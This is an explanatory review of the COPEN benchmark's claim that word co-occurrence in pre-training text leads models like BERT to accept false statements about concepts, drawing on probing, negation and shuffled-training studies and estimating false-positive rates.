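# Whether word co-occurrence in pre-training text makes language models accept false statements about concepts

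## The claim and the terms it uses

A language model is a program that learns, from a very large body of text, which words tend to appear together. Researchers often test what a model has learned about the world by asking it to judge whether short statements are true or false. *COPEN* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) about classes of things, such as monuments and mammals. The tested models often judged false statements about these classes to be true. Peng and colleagues proposed that the models made these errors because the words in the false statements had appeared together in the text from which the models learned.

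Their example is a Wikipedia passage on the Temple of Agriculture, a fifteenth-century site in Beijing. The passage first mentions that the World Monuments Fund, a conservation organisation, put one of the temple's halls on its 1998 watch list. Two sentences later it comes to the preservation of the "painted decoration". The word "Monuments" is there only as part of a name, and the decoration belongs to some buildings under repair, so a reader learns nothing from the passage about what monuments are for. Peng and colleagues suggested that a model trained on it may all the same be more likely to accept the statement "Monuments are used for decoration", which they treat as false. (To accept a statement here is just to output "true" for it.)

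They put the claim more strongly in some places than in others. The heading over their analysis is "Word co-occurrence causes conceptual hallucination", where conceptual hallucination is their term for a model's acceptance of a property that a concept does not have. In the text beneath the heading, they call the same idea a hypothesis, and their evidence for it is a correlation. They use causal language again in their conclusion. The temple passage is an illustration, and they did not train a model without it to see whether the judgment about monuments changed.

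The claim is really three claims, and each needs its own test:

1. The words of the false statement occur together in the text on which the model was trained.
2. Training on that text left an association between those words in the model.
3. The model accepts the false statement because of that association, and would have been less likely to accept it otherwise.

A search of the text can establish that the words occur together. To find the association, a researcher has to examine the model, preferably before it has been trained to judge statements. The "because" is harder to establish, since it depends on what the same model would have done if the text had been different. Two words may occur together once or twice in billions of words of text without leaving a measurable association in the model. The model may also have the association but accept the statement for another reason. For example,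 a model that answered "true" to everything would accept the statement about monuments regardless of the temple passage.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

COPEN's analysis centres on BERT, a model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues built at Google (*BERT*, 2018) and that learns in two stages.

A language model is first pre-trained on a large body of text called the pre-training corpus. BERT's corpus consisted of books (about 800 million words) and the running text of English Wikipedia (about 2,500 million words). The pre-training procedure picks 15 per cent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, hides most of them, and has the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. After each attempt, it adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the next prediction slightly better. A model trained this way is called a masked language model.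 Nobody labels anything as true or false at this stage, so the model learns only from the text. Wikipedia supplied roughly three quarters of that text, so a Wikipedia passage is a sensible place to look for the source of an error in BERT.

A pre-trained BERT can fill gaps in sentences, but it has no output that means "true" or "false". Fine-tuning, as Devlin and colleagues do it, provides one by adding a small output layer and then continuing to train all of the parameters on labelled examples of a single task. In COPEN's conceptual property judgment (CPJ) task, the examples are statements about concepts, labelled "true" or "false".

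So a verdict from a fine-tuned BERT depends on both pre-training and fine-tuning, and a mistake could come from either. Peng and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They write that a model with so many adjustable parameters will fit the task partly through information in the labelled examples, and they therefore treat its fine-tuned score as an upper bound on what it had learned about concepts beforehand. But their analysis of co-occurrence uses fine-tuned models, so training on other sentences, which can change every parameter in the model, comes between the temple passage and the verdict on monuments.

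### Concepts and generic statements

In COPEN, a concept is a class of things, such as football club, and an entity is a single named thing, such as the club Inter Milan. Earlier tests of language models mostly covered entities and the relations between them, and ignored concepts. Peng and colleagues studied concepts for that reason, and because they regard knowledge of concepts as fundamental to human thought. They note that this knowledge is hard to test for because it is often common sense that writers leave unstated. For example, a biography usually gives its subject's place of birth, but a text that mentions a monument rarely explains what monuments are for.

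The difference matters because the stronger causal work on co-occurrence concerns facts about named entities. A finding about how models handle people's birthplaces does not by itself show how they handle statements about what monuments are for.

Statements about concepts also have an unusual logic. "Monuments are used for decoration" is a generic statement, or generic. *GenericsKB* (Bhakthavatsalam, Anastasiades and Clark, 2020), the collection from which COPEN draws its true statements, describes a generic as a blanket statement about the members of a category, such as "Tigers are striped". "Blanket" is slightly too strong, because generics allow exceptions. "Birds fly" is accepted as true even though, as *Genericity* (Cohen, 2022) points out, penguins do not fly.

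Counting the exceptions does not settle whether a generic is true either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* notes that people accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only about one tick in a hundred carries it, and reject "books are paperbacks" although most books are. A generic does not mean the same as a sentence with "all", "most" or "some", and philosophers and linguists still disagree about what it does mean.

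This makes COPEN's own example less clear-cut than it looks. The statement is true of some monuments, which surely do decorate the squares they stand in. It is false only as a claim about what monuments in general are for, which is the reading the example needs. A model that accepts it makes a mistake, but a milder one than accepting a statement that is true of no monuments. Exceptions are also a problem for Peng and colleagues' rule that any property of a concept belongs to the narrower concepts under it. The rule correctly implies that horses, as mammals, produce milk, but it also implies that penguins, as birds, can fly.

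### Wrong verdicts and the word "hallucination"

A model judging statements makes a false positive error when it accepts a false statement and a false negative error when it rejects a true one. The co-occurrence hypothesis is meant to explain false positives. Peng and colleagues broke down the errors of six models and found that more than half of each model's errors were false positives, which led them to look for a cause.

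A model's false-positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of its errors that are false positives. The rate is the number of false statements the model accepts divided by the number of false statements it judges. Suppose a model judges 100 true and 100 false statements, accepts 40 of the false ones and rejects 10 of the true ones. Its false-positive rate is 40 per cent, and false positives make up 80 per cent of its errors (40 out of 50). A much better model that accepts 4 of the false statements and rejects 1 of the true ones has a false-positive rate of 4 per cent, but false positives still make up 80 per cent of its errors. A high share shows that a model accepts false statements more often than it rejects true ones, but not how often it accepts false statements.

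"Hallucination" is the more troublesome word. When COPEN appeared, the standard account was *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which Peng and colleagues cite. It defined hallucination as generated text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source the model was given. In one of its examples, an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the model's summary gives the year as 2021. Ji and colleagues called this an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the source. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts, and it may be true.

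The meaning of "hallucination" has since broadened. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the term was applied first to translations unrelated to the original, then to summaries, then to any fluent output that is factually wrong, and recently to the actions of AI agents, such as trying to click a button that is not on the page. The paper's own definition covers all of these uses. It counts an output as a hallucination if it makes a claim that is false by whatever standard of truth the task uses. In COPEN, a conceptual hallucination is only a wrong answer of "true" to a statement. That fits the 2026 definition but fits the 2022 one poorly, because there is no source document to be unfaithful to and BERT does not write prose.

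There is a mathematical link between wrong verdicts and invented text, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, worked out. They start from a model that generates text and use it as a judge: a piece of text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They then prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is its rate of wrong verdicts on an even mixture of valid texts and randomly chosen errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous texts. δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text at the threshold, which the paper argues is small after pre-training. When there are far more wrong answers than right ones, as with a stranger's birthday, the two subtracted terms are small, and a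 model that judges validity badly must also generate errors at about twice the rate of its wrong verdicts. The result does not apply directly to COPEN, whose verdicts come from an output layer added in fine-tuning rather than from a pre-trained model's probabilities.

Published "hallucination rates" are no guide to COPEN's findings either. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, scores 4 per cent. The rate depends heavily on how readily a model declines to answer, but a model doing the CPJ task cannot decline because it has to output "true" or "false".

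### Co-occurrence and correlation

Word co-occurrence is the appearance of two or more words in the same stretch of text, whatever the text says about them. A sentence denying that monuments are used for decoration would count as much as one asserting it. Whether words co-occur can depend on the length of stretch chosen. In the temple passage, "monuments" and "decoration" co-occur if the unit is a paragraph or an article, but not if it is a sentence. COPEN uses whole documents and scores them with BM25, a search-engine formula for how well a document matches a query.

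Peng and colleagues had reason to suspect co-occurrence before they looked at these errors. Another of COPEN's tasks asks which of several entities is most like a given one. For Inter Milan, the right answer is Pohang Steelers, another football club, but the city of Milan appears alongside Inter Milan more often. To stop models from succeeding through co-occurrence alone, they filtered out questions in which the right answer was closer to the given entity than the wrong ones were, by a measure of word similarity that largely reflects co-occurrence. The idea that frequency in pre-training text misleads models remains current, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) develops a mathematical version of it for models that generate text.

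For the CPJ statements, they report a strong positive correlation between how well a false statement matches some Wikipedia document and how often models accept it. Even a perfect correlation would not settle the claim, because a third factor, a confounder, could produce both. For example, monuments and decoration may appear in the same documents because the things themselves are related, and a model may accept the statement linking them because it is close to true, without any effect from the shared documents.

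### The models then and now

COPEN came out in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, when researchers commonly studied models like BERT. Peng and colleagues tested BERT and its close relative RoBERTa, two models that predict text from left to right (GPT-2 and GPT-Neo), and two that turn one piece of text into another (BART and T5). The largest was a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters. They left out GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, to which they had limited access.

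The two main versions of BERT have 110 million and 340 million parameters. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), about 25,000 times as many as the smaller BERT. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that BERT and its relatives are not generative, and that since ChatGPT, "large language model" has mainly meant models that produce text one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. Finding out whether COPEN's result holds for these generative models requires experiments.

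Models like BERT take little compute to run, and engineers still use them to search document collections and to filter the training text for larger models. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) released two new ones in October 2026, with 150 million and 380 million parameters. Both are about the size of the original BERT models and learned by restoring hidden words, but from several hundred times as much text.

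## How masked-word training could make a model accept a false statement

The co-occurrence hypothesis is right only if pre-training associates "monuments" with "decoration" and fine-tuning teaches the model to answer "true" because of that association. Experiments support the idea that pre-training creates such associations and that models like BERT depend on them to fill gaps in sentences. The claim about fine-tuning is more speculative.

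### What the training rewards

Suppose BERT's training text contains the sentence "The monuments have lost their painted decoration", and the pre-training procedure picks "decoration" as a word to predict. Devlin and colleagues replaced a picked token with a blank marker 80 per cent of the time and with a random token 10 per cent of the time, and left it unchanged in the remaining 10 per cent. In each case BERT assigns a probability to every one of the 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The procedure then works out a penalty, the loss, from the probability of the original token:

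loss = −log p(original token | rest of the text)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 per cent gives a loss of 4.6, and a probability of 2 per cent gives 3.9. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss.

The formula for the masked-word training loss has no term for what a sentence asserts. If "monuments" helps the model predict a masked "decoration", using that association lowers the loss, whether the writer was explaining what monuments are for, denying that they are decorative or naming the World Monuments Fund.

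BERT stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in its vocabulary, and associations between words can appear in these vectors. *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (Li, Li and Risteski, 2023) studies a single-layer version of BERT's architecture and an artificial corpus in which every word belongs to one topic and each document mixes a few topics. It proves that when training can adjust only the vectors, the loss is lowest if words on the same topic have, on average, more similar vectors than words on different topics. It also reports this pattern in a real BERT trained on Wikipedia, where the vector for "mozart" was closer to the one for "beethoven" than to those for "lizard" or "algebra".

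BERT could learn to associate "monuments" with "decoration" from thousands of documents about old buildings, so removing the temple passage from the training text might change nothing.

### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, proposed it as a measure of word association. For words x and y,

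PMI(x, y) = log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ]

where P(x) is the probability that a passage contains x, and P(x, y) the probability that it contains both words. A PMI of zero means that the words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts.

In an invented corpus of 1,000,000 passages, "monuments" appears in 2,000, "decoration" in 5,000, and both words in 80. If the words were unrelated, about 10 passages would contain both (1,000,000 × 0.002 × 0.005). The actual count is eight times as high, so the PMI is log 8, which is 3 in base 2 or 2.08 with natural logarithms.

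Suppose a model learns this ratio and gives "decoration" eight times its usual probability when "monuments" is nearby. When "decoration" is the hidden word in such a passage, the loss falls by 2.08, the same as the PMI. The loss falls by this much even if all 80 passages are about restoration work and none is about what monuments are for.

Masked training does not learn exactly this quantity, because the model also uses the rest of the text. Zhang and Hashimoto (2021), in *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling*, proved that when the loss is low, the model's estimates must be close to the *conditional* mutual information in the data, which is how much one word helps to predict another once the surrounding words are known. In the temple passage, "painted" and "preservation" already make "decoration" likely, so "Monuments" may add almost nothing to the prediction.

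Zhang and Hashimoto used statistical association to guess which words in short sentences were grammatically linked. Conditional mutual information taken from BERT found 59 per cent of the links. Plain PMI found 34 per cent, not much better than the 28.5 per cent for random guessing. A count of shared passages is therefore only a rough guide to what BERT has learned. But "Monuments are used for decoration" has few other words to predict "decoration" from, so an association with "monuments" could matter more there than in a long passage.

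### From an association to a verdict

A statement that BERT classifies as true or false contains no masked word, so a raised probability for "decoration" cannot directly determine the result. BERT puts a special token in front of the statement and, layer by layer, computes a vector for it that draws on all the other words. The output layer added in fine-tuning uses only the final version of this vector (768 numbers in the smaller BERT) to compute scores for "true" and "false". An association between two words can therefore lead BERT to accept a false statement only if it changes this vector in a way that raises the score for "true" relative to "false".

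Fine-tuning can train the output layer to accept statements whose words fit together. People wrote COPEN's true statements, whereas Peng and colleagues made the false ones by swapping in the name of a different concept. The words of a true statement will therefore tend to fit together better, so a model can lower its loss on the labelled examples by learning to accept statements whose words fit. A model that learns this will also tend to accept a false statement whose words happen to fit.

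A learned association between words could change a model's answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model computes a score s and converts it into a probability of "true" with the usual formula 1/(1 + e^−s). If s is −0.5, the probability is 38 per cent and the model answers "false". If the association between "monuments" and "decoration" adds 1 to the score, the probability rises to 62 per cent and the answer changes to "true". Peng and colleagues did not break down BERT's scores in this way, so this explanation of the errors is a conjecture.

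Their results suggest that BERT's true-or-false judgments depend a good deal on fine-tuning. They also tested BERT without further training, by adding "true" or "false" to each statement and checking which word made the concept's name more probable. The smaller BERT was right 49.4 per cent of the time, no better than chance. It reached 61.6 per cent when they trained only an output layer and left the rest of BERT unchanged, and 68.1 per cent with full fine-tuning. Whatever associations BERT had after pre-training, it needed training on labelled examples before it could use them to judge truth.

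### Which words BERT depends on

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, measured how much pre-trained models depend on co-occurrence when they fill gaps. They tested facts about named entities and did not fine-tune the models.

They took Wikipedia sentences that express a fact recorded in Wikidata, a public database, and hid the words that complete the fact. In a sentence about Columbus, for example, they hid the date of death, "20 May 1506". They then hid some of the remaining words as well, to find out how much worse the prediction became. They chose these clue words in three ways:

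- **Knowledge-dependent** words are those from which the database would give the answer: "Columbus" and "died".
- **Positionally close** words are the nearest ones: "died" and "was".
- **Highly co-occurring** words have the highest PMI with the answer across Wikipedia: "Columbus" and "explorer".

Randomly chosen words were also hidden as a baseline. Each sentence had the same number of words hidden each time, and there were about 4.8 million test cases for each kind of clue.

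The score is the reciprocal rank of the right answer, which is 1 if the model ranks that answer first, 1/2 if second, and so on, with zero for anything below hundredth place. If hiding the clues moves the right answer from first place to fourth, the score drops by 0.75. The average drop is the model's "dependence" on that kind of clue.

Li and colleagues then tested whether dependence on each kind of clue correlates with success. They retested each model on the facts it had completed correctly in the Wikipedia sentence, using short prompts in several wordings. A model did well on a fact if it ranked the right answer highly and gave the same answer whatever the wording. The table shows the dependences and their correlations with this success for the smaller versions of BERT (the case-sensitive one) and RoBERTa.

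| Clue words hidden | BERT: dependence | BERT: correlation with success | RoBERTa: dependence | RoBERTa: correlation with success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-dependent | 0.159 | +0.152 | 0.135 | +0.243 |
| Positionally close | 0.409 | −0.216 | 0.393 | −0.041 |
| Highly co-occurring | 0.178 | +0.001 | 0.209 | +0.097 |
| Random | 0.108 | −0.082 | 0.105 | −0.020 |

Position has by far the largest effect in both models. When Li and colleagues hid the nearest words, BERT's accuracy fell from 36 per cent to under 3 per cent. Co-occurrence has the second-largest effect, only slightly ahead of knowledge in BERT (0.178 against 0.159) but more clearly ahead in RoBERTa (0.209 against 0.135). Hiding random words also lowers performance, so part of each figure comes simply from having more gaps in the sentence. Subtracting that part leaves 0.070 for co-occurrence and 0.050 for knowledge in BERT,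 and 0.104 and 0.030 in RoBERTa.

Even these gaps are hard to interpret, because the clues overlap. "Columbus" is both a knowledge clue and a co-occurrence clue, and across the data set 44 per cent of the words in the two groups were the same. Li and colleagues argue that this is not a problem, since they average over each set of clues separately and the sets are rarely identical. But with so many shared words, the two averages cannot differ by much, and neither measures only its own kind of clue.

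In all 17 models that Li and colleagues tested, dependence on knowledge clues correlates weakly with better answers, and dependence on nearby words correlates weakly with worse ones. Dependence on co-occurring words makes little difference, with a correlation with success between about zero and 0.16. If co-occurrence were mainly a source of error, this correlation should be negative.

The study is causal in a limited sense. Li and colleagues changed the sentence in front of the model and measured the effect on its answer, which shows that the answer depends on the hidden words. They did not change the pre-training corpus, so they did not show that the dependence arose because the words occur together there. (Other researchers have tried to estimate that effect from counts of words in the corpus.)

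### Negated and misleading prompts

Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning but keeps nearly all its words, so it is a good way to separate the effects of truth and word co-occurrence on a model's predictions. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, gave models pairs of prompts such as "Birds can ..." and "Birds cannot ...". The larger BERT model completed both with "fly". For "A beagle is not a type of ...", its top prediction was "dog".

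Most of Kassner and Schütze's prompts concern named entities, but one group comes from ConceptNet, a collection of common-sense knowledge, and resembles COPEN's statements. In this group, the larger BERT gave the same first answer with and without the negation only 31 per cent of the time. The rest of its ranking changed much less, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two lists of candidate words. BERT generally assigned slightly lower probabilities to its answers to negated prompts, but Kassner and Schütze found no probability cut-off that separated true completions from false ones.

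They also put a misleading word in front of prompts that the larger BERT had completed correctly. With "Talk? Birds can ...", its answer changed from "fly" to "talk", although the prompt only contains the word and doesn't claim that birds talk. On the ConceptNet prompts, accuracy fell by 52 percentage points when the added word was random and by 83 points when it was a wrong answer that BERT had already ranked highly. There were only 146 of these prompts, but highly ranked wrong answers also reduced accuracy more than random words did on the much larger sets of facts about entities. This larger drop fits the idea that existing associations mislead the model. But part of the effect may be a tendency to repeat whatever word has just appeared, which has nothing to do with the pre-training corpus.

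Another of Kassner and Schütze's experiments is more relevant to COPEN because it includes fine-tuning. They trained a BERT from scratch on an artificial language of sentences such as "x is good" and "x is not bad", with as many negative sentences as positive ones. After pre-training, it could complete about 90 per cent of the sentences it had met but only 20 per cent of new ones. After they fine-tuned it to classify sentences as true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly. Fine-tuning can evidently teach a distinction that masked prediction did not. However, the artificial language was very regular, with 200 subjects and ten pairs of opposite adjectives, and a false sentence was just a true one with "not" added or removed. COPEN's false statements have no such marker. Kassner and Schütze suspected that ordinary models handle negation badly because negated sentences are rare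 in their training text. Researchers can test this by changing the proportion of negated sentences.

### Training on shuffled sentences

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) tested how much a model can do with co-occurrence alone. They pre-trained a RoBERTa model on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words within every sentence, which destroys most of the grammar but keeps the same words together. They then fine-tuned the model on normal sentences for a range of language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

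The model trained on shuffled text scored on average only 3.3 percentage points below one trained on normal text. A third model, trained on words drawn at random according to their frequency, scored 18 points below the normal one. Drawing words this way removes co-occurrence as well as word order. Most of the benefit of pre-training for these tasks can therefore come from learning which words occur together.

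Shuffling did weaken some abilities. In one test without fine-tuning, the models had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. The normal model was right 91 per cent of the time and the shuffled one 59 per cent. Sinha and colleagues also found that shuffling the fine-tuning sentences lowered the scores on most tasks, so the shuffled model must have learned some word order from the normal sentences used in fine-tuning.

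Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, objected that the shuffling had not removed word order completely. It moved whole words, so the pieces of a long word stayed in sequence, and neighbouring words in short sentences often stayed together by accident. A simple classifier could use the shuffled model's vectors to tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence up to 72 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. Ravishankar and colleagues also tried harder tasks, such as working out who "he" is in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". The shuffled model scored 8.1 points below the unshuffled model on a group of tasks like this.

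Shuffling the words in the training text seems to do little harm to a model's knowledge about the world. In *Word Order and World Knowledge*, Zhao, Ravishankar and colleagues (2024) tested the same models on analogies such as "Beijing is to China as Washington is to the USA" and found only slight differences between shuffled and normal training.

These experiments show that co-occurrence is enough for a good score on many tasks, but an ordinary BERT, which was trained on text in normal word order, may also use other information. None of the experiments tested whether the shuffled model accepts more false statements about concepts, which would test the COPEN hypothesis more directly.

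### When co-occurrence is a good guide

It makes sense for models to rely on co-occurrence because it often reflects facts about the world. For example, texts about ducks mention water because ducks live on it. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that much of the structure of the world can be inferred from the distribution of words in text. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) reports that a language model can often recover the order of a sentence's words from the words alone, so the order adds less meaning than one might expect. If so, the words of a statement are usually good evidence of what its writer meant, and often of whether it is true.

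Suppose the words are closely associated in 90 out of 100 true statements and in 40 out of 100 false ones. A model that accepts a statement whenever its words are associated will be right 75 per cent of the time, while a model that guesses will be right 50 per cent of the time. Of the first model's 50 errors, 40 will be false positives, all on statements whose words are associated. Its false-positive rate will therefore rise with co-occurrence, as Peng and colleagues found for BERT, even though relying on co-occurrence makes it more accurate overall.

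Peng and colleagues call the correlation that the models pick up "spurious". That is fair for the temple passage, where the two words are almost unrelated, but too strong for co-occurrence in general. A model errs by giving co-occurrence too much weight when a statement contains better evidence, such as the word "not", or when the association is real but the particular claim is false.

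## Collecting concept statements and counting the false ones a model accepts

Testing the co-occurrence hypothesis requires many false statements about concepts. Collections of general knowledge contain few of them, because people have little reason to write down, for example, that reptiles do not produce milk. According to *NegatER* (2020), which proposes a method for finding such statements, expert annotation is accurate but costly, and random sampling is efficient but inaccurate. For the CPJ task, Peng and colleagues generated false statements automatically and then paid people to check them.

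### Making false statements by swapping concepts

Peng and colleagues first assembled a tree of 446 concepts from Wikidata and a similar database, DBpedia. They then searched GenericsKB for sentences that mention each concept by name, such as "Mammals raise their young on milk", and used these as the true statements. To make false statements, they replaced the concept's name with another concept's name, as in "Reptiles raise their young on milk". The words "raise their young on milk" can therefore appear in both true and false statements, so to tell them apart, a model has to judge whether the property fits the concept.

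CPJ takes its statements from *GenericsKB*, whose 27 hand-written rules reject any sentence that contains a negation. Swapping one concept for another does not add a negation, so BERT's trouble with "not", which Kassner and Schütze demonstrated, is unlikely to explain its mistakes on CPJ.

The source, *GenericsKB*, contains some poor sentences, such as "All results are confidential" and "Democracy is four wolves and a lamb voting on what to have for lunch". Two annotators read 100 random sentences from the best part of the collection and judged 85 per cent to be useful general truths.

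Swapping the concept in a true statement for another is riskier, because the new statement may also be true. For example, "Mammals have lungs" becomes "Birds have lungs". A swap to a narrower concept is especially likely to produce a true statement, since most of what is true of animals is also true of mammals. Checking whether the new statement is already in the collection does not help much. As *UnCommonSense* (2022) points out, a statement missing from a knowledge base is merely unknown, and may well be true.

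*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022), another benchmark of properties and concepts, gives an example. Researchers had often used a data set in which volunteers listed the properties of everyday things, and had treated every property that nobody listed for a thing as false of it. The volunteers had listed "can breathe" for only 6 of the 152 animals, so a model that correctly attributed breathing to any of the other 146 would have lost marks.

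Other swaps produce statements that are too obviously false to test a model well. In *COMPS*, models chose which of two concepts has a property, and their accuracy was as much as 25 percentage points lower when the concepts were similar (a walrus and a shark, for "is a mammal") than when they were randomly paired (a bear and a bottle, for "can breathe"). A false-positive rate therefore depends on the choice of false statements as well as on the model. Peng and colleagues report their results for close and distant swaps together.

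### Checking the labels

Annotators with no background in linguistics then checked that each statement had the right label, was grammatical and described a property of a concept. Four people checked each statement initially labelled "false", and the majority decided. One person checked each of the others. One of the paper's authors and an experienced annotator each inspected a tenth of the results. They accepted the work only if no more than 3 per cent of the sample had obvious errors (such as marking "The sun has two eyes" as true) and the four annotators agreed more than 85 per cent of the time.

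It makes sense to spend the most effort on the swapped statements because they matter most for counting false positives. But each true statement gets only one check. If an annotator accepts a sentence that is not really true and BERT rejects it, BERT's correct answer counts as a false negative.

Collecting more annotator votes also cannot settle what a generic statement means, because four annotators may all make the same debatable decision about whether "Monuments are used for decoration" is true when only some monuments are decorative.

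The finished data set has 8,855 statements:

| Set | Statements | Concepts | Some of the top-level concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3,274 | 215 | organisation, person, language, currency |
| Development | 823 | 195 | the same as for training |
| Test | 4,758 | 178 | species, food, place, device, disease |

Peng and colleagues used the development statements to decide when to stop training. They took the training and development concepts from 11 top-level branches of the tree and the test concepts from 12 others, so that a model could not learn about the test concepts during fine-tuning. When they mixed all the statements and divided them at random instead, BERT's accuracy after fine-tuning rose from 68.1 to 75.4 per cent. Keeping the branches apart makes the test a better measure of what BERT learned in pre-training. It also means BERT has to judge statements about animals and foods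 after learning to tell true from false on statements about organisations and people.

### Three ways to get a verdict

Peng and colleagues obtained verdicts from the models by three methods.

**Zero-shot scoring** needs no further training. The researcher puts the statement into a template, once with the word "true" and once with "false", and takes the version the model scores better. The score can be based on the probability of the concept's name, of the answer word or of the whole prompt. Peng and colleagues tried all three and reported the best. For BERT the accuracies were 49.4, 47.2 and 49.2 per cent, so the choice made little difference.

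**A linear classifier** is a single output layer that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in BERT's final vector. Training adjusts only these weights, not BERT itself. Such a simple classifier cannot learn much on its own, so a good score suggests that the information was already in the vector.

**Fine-tuning** adjusts all of BERT's parameters along with the output layer, and usually gives the highest accuracy.

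The table gives the accuracy of the base-size version of each model, in per cent. The last two columns are averages over three training runs.

| Model | Zero-shot | Linear classifier | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 49.4 | 61.6 | 68.1 |
| RoBERTa | 49.2 | 61.9 | 72.0 |
| GPT-2 | 51.5 | 64.8 | 70.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 52.2 | 62.2 | 68.2 |
| BART | 48.7 | 58.5 | 68.2 |
| T5 | 55.9 | 66.9 | 72.5 |

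People scored 91.4 per cent.

All the zero-shot scores are close to 50 per cent, which is chance. Mistakes at that level are weak evidence of what a model has learned, so the error analysis has to use the fine-tuned models.

A model with a poor zero-shot score may still have learned something about concepts in pre-training. *COMPS* also tested 22 pre-trained models, including BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, without further training. Misra and colleagues compared the probability that a model gave to "can fly" after "A robin" and after "A penguin". On average, the probability was higher after the right concept 68.4 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. The two benchmarks use different statements, and some of the *COMPS* pairs are easy, but the result suggests that having BERT predict the word "true" is a bad way to find out what it has learned.

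Newer models can show the same gap. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested six pre-trained models on statements with and without negation. Linear classifiers could tell from the models' internal vectors whether the negated statements were true, with almost no errors, yet several models made little use of this information in their answers. Further training as assistants corrected the answers. The linear classifier for BERT was much less accurate, at 61.6 per cent, so BERT's vector either contains less information about truth or holds it in a form that does not carry over from organisations to animals.

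### From the share of errors to the false-positive rate

Peng and colleagues report what percentage of each fine-tuned model's errors were false positives: 78.0% for BERT, 72.5% for RoBERTa, 64.6% for GPT-2, 52.5% for GPT-Neo, 65.9% for BART and 58.3% for T5. Converting these shares into false-positive rates also requires the number of errors and the number of false statements.

BERT classified 68.1 per cent of the 4,758 statements correctly, so it made about 1,518 errors. If 78.0 per cent of these were false positives, it accepted about 1,184 false statements and rejected about 334 true ones.

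The number of false statements in the test set is harder to find. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *KoLA*, a larger benchmark that reuses the CPJ task, list its test set among those not publicly disclosed, so outsiders cannot simply count the labels. But Peng and colleagues mention that four people checked 2,159 of the test statements, and these are the ones that began with the label "false". Using that number as an approximation gives

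false-positive rate ≈ 1,184 / 2,159 ≈ 55 per cent

false-negative rate ≈ 334 / (4,758 − 2,159) ≈ 13 per cent

BERT accepted more than half of the false statements and rejected about one in eight of the true ones. These figures are estimates because the annotators changed some labels.

Another result suggests that it is roughly right. Six of the 16 model versions scored exactly 47.2 per cent in the zero-shot test that compares only the answer words. Each probably gave the same answer to every statement, which would mean that 47.2 per cent of the statements have one label and 52.8 per cent the other. There would then be either about 2,246 false statements, giving BERT a false-positive rate of 53 per cent, or about 2,512, giving it a rate of 47 per cent.

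Wrong labels probably explain little of BERT's false-positive rate. On statements checked by four annotators, an annotator disagreed with the majority of the other three about 9 per cent of the time. Even if 9 per cent of the 2,159 "false" statements were really true and BERT accepted all of them, its false-positive rate on the rest would still be about 50 per cent.

The published scores for people and BERT are also not directly comparable, because the human score of 91.4 per cent comes only from those 2,159 statements, whereas BERT's 68.1 per cent covers the whole test set. Most of the 2,159 are presumably false, so it is fairer to compare the human score with BERT's accuracy on false statements, which is only about 45 per cent by the same estimate. The gap between people and BERT on these statements is then about twice the gap between the published scores.

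### A general leaning towards "true"

A model could accept many false statements because it is biased toward answering "true", even without any association between particular words. If fine-tuning left BERT's score for "true" a little too high for every statement, BERT would accept more false statements and reject fewer true ones. Most of its errors would then be false positives, as Peng and colleagues found.

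Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates this kind of leaning from the ability to tell true from false. The ability is called sensitivity (d′) and the leaning is called the criterion (c). Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use these formulas to study how language models decide whether to act:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

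c = −½ · [z(H) + z(FA)]

For CPJ, H is the proportion of true statements that a model accepts and FA is its false-positive rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A model that guesses has a d′ of zero. A negative c means the model is biased towards "true".

By the estimates above, BERT accepts 87 per cent of the true statements and 55 per cent of the false ones. The z values of these rates are about 1.13 and 0.12, which give a d′ of 1.0 and a c of −0.6. The table shows the same calculation for all six models, again assuming 2,159 false statements.

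| Model | False positives as share of errors | Estimated false-positive rate | Estimated false-negative rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
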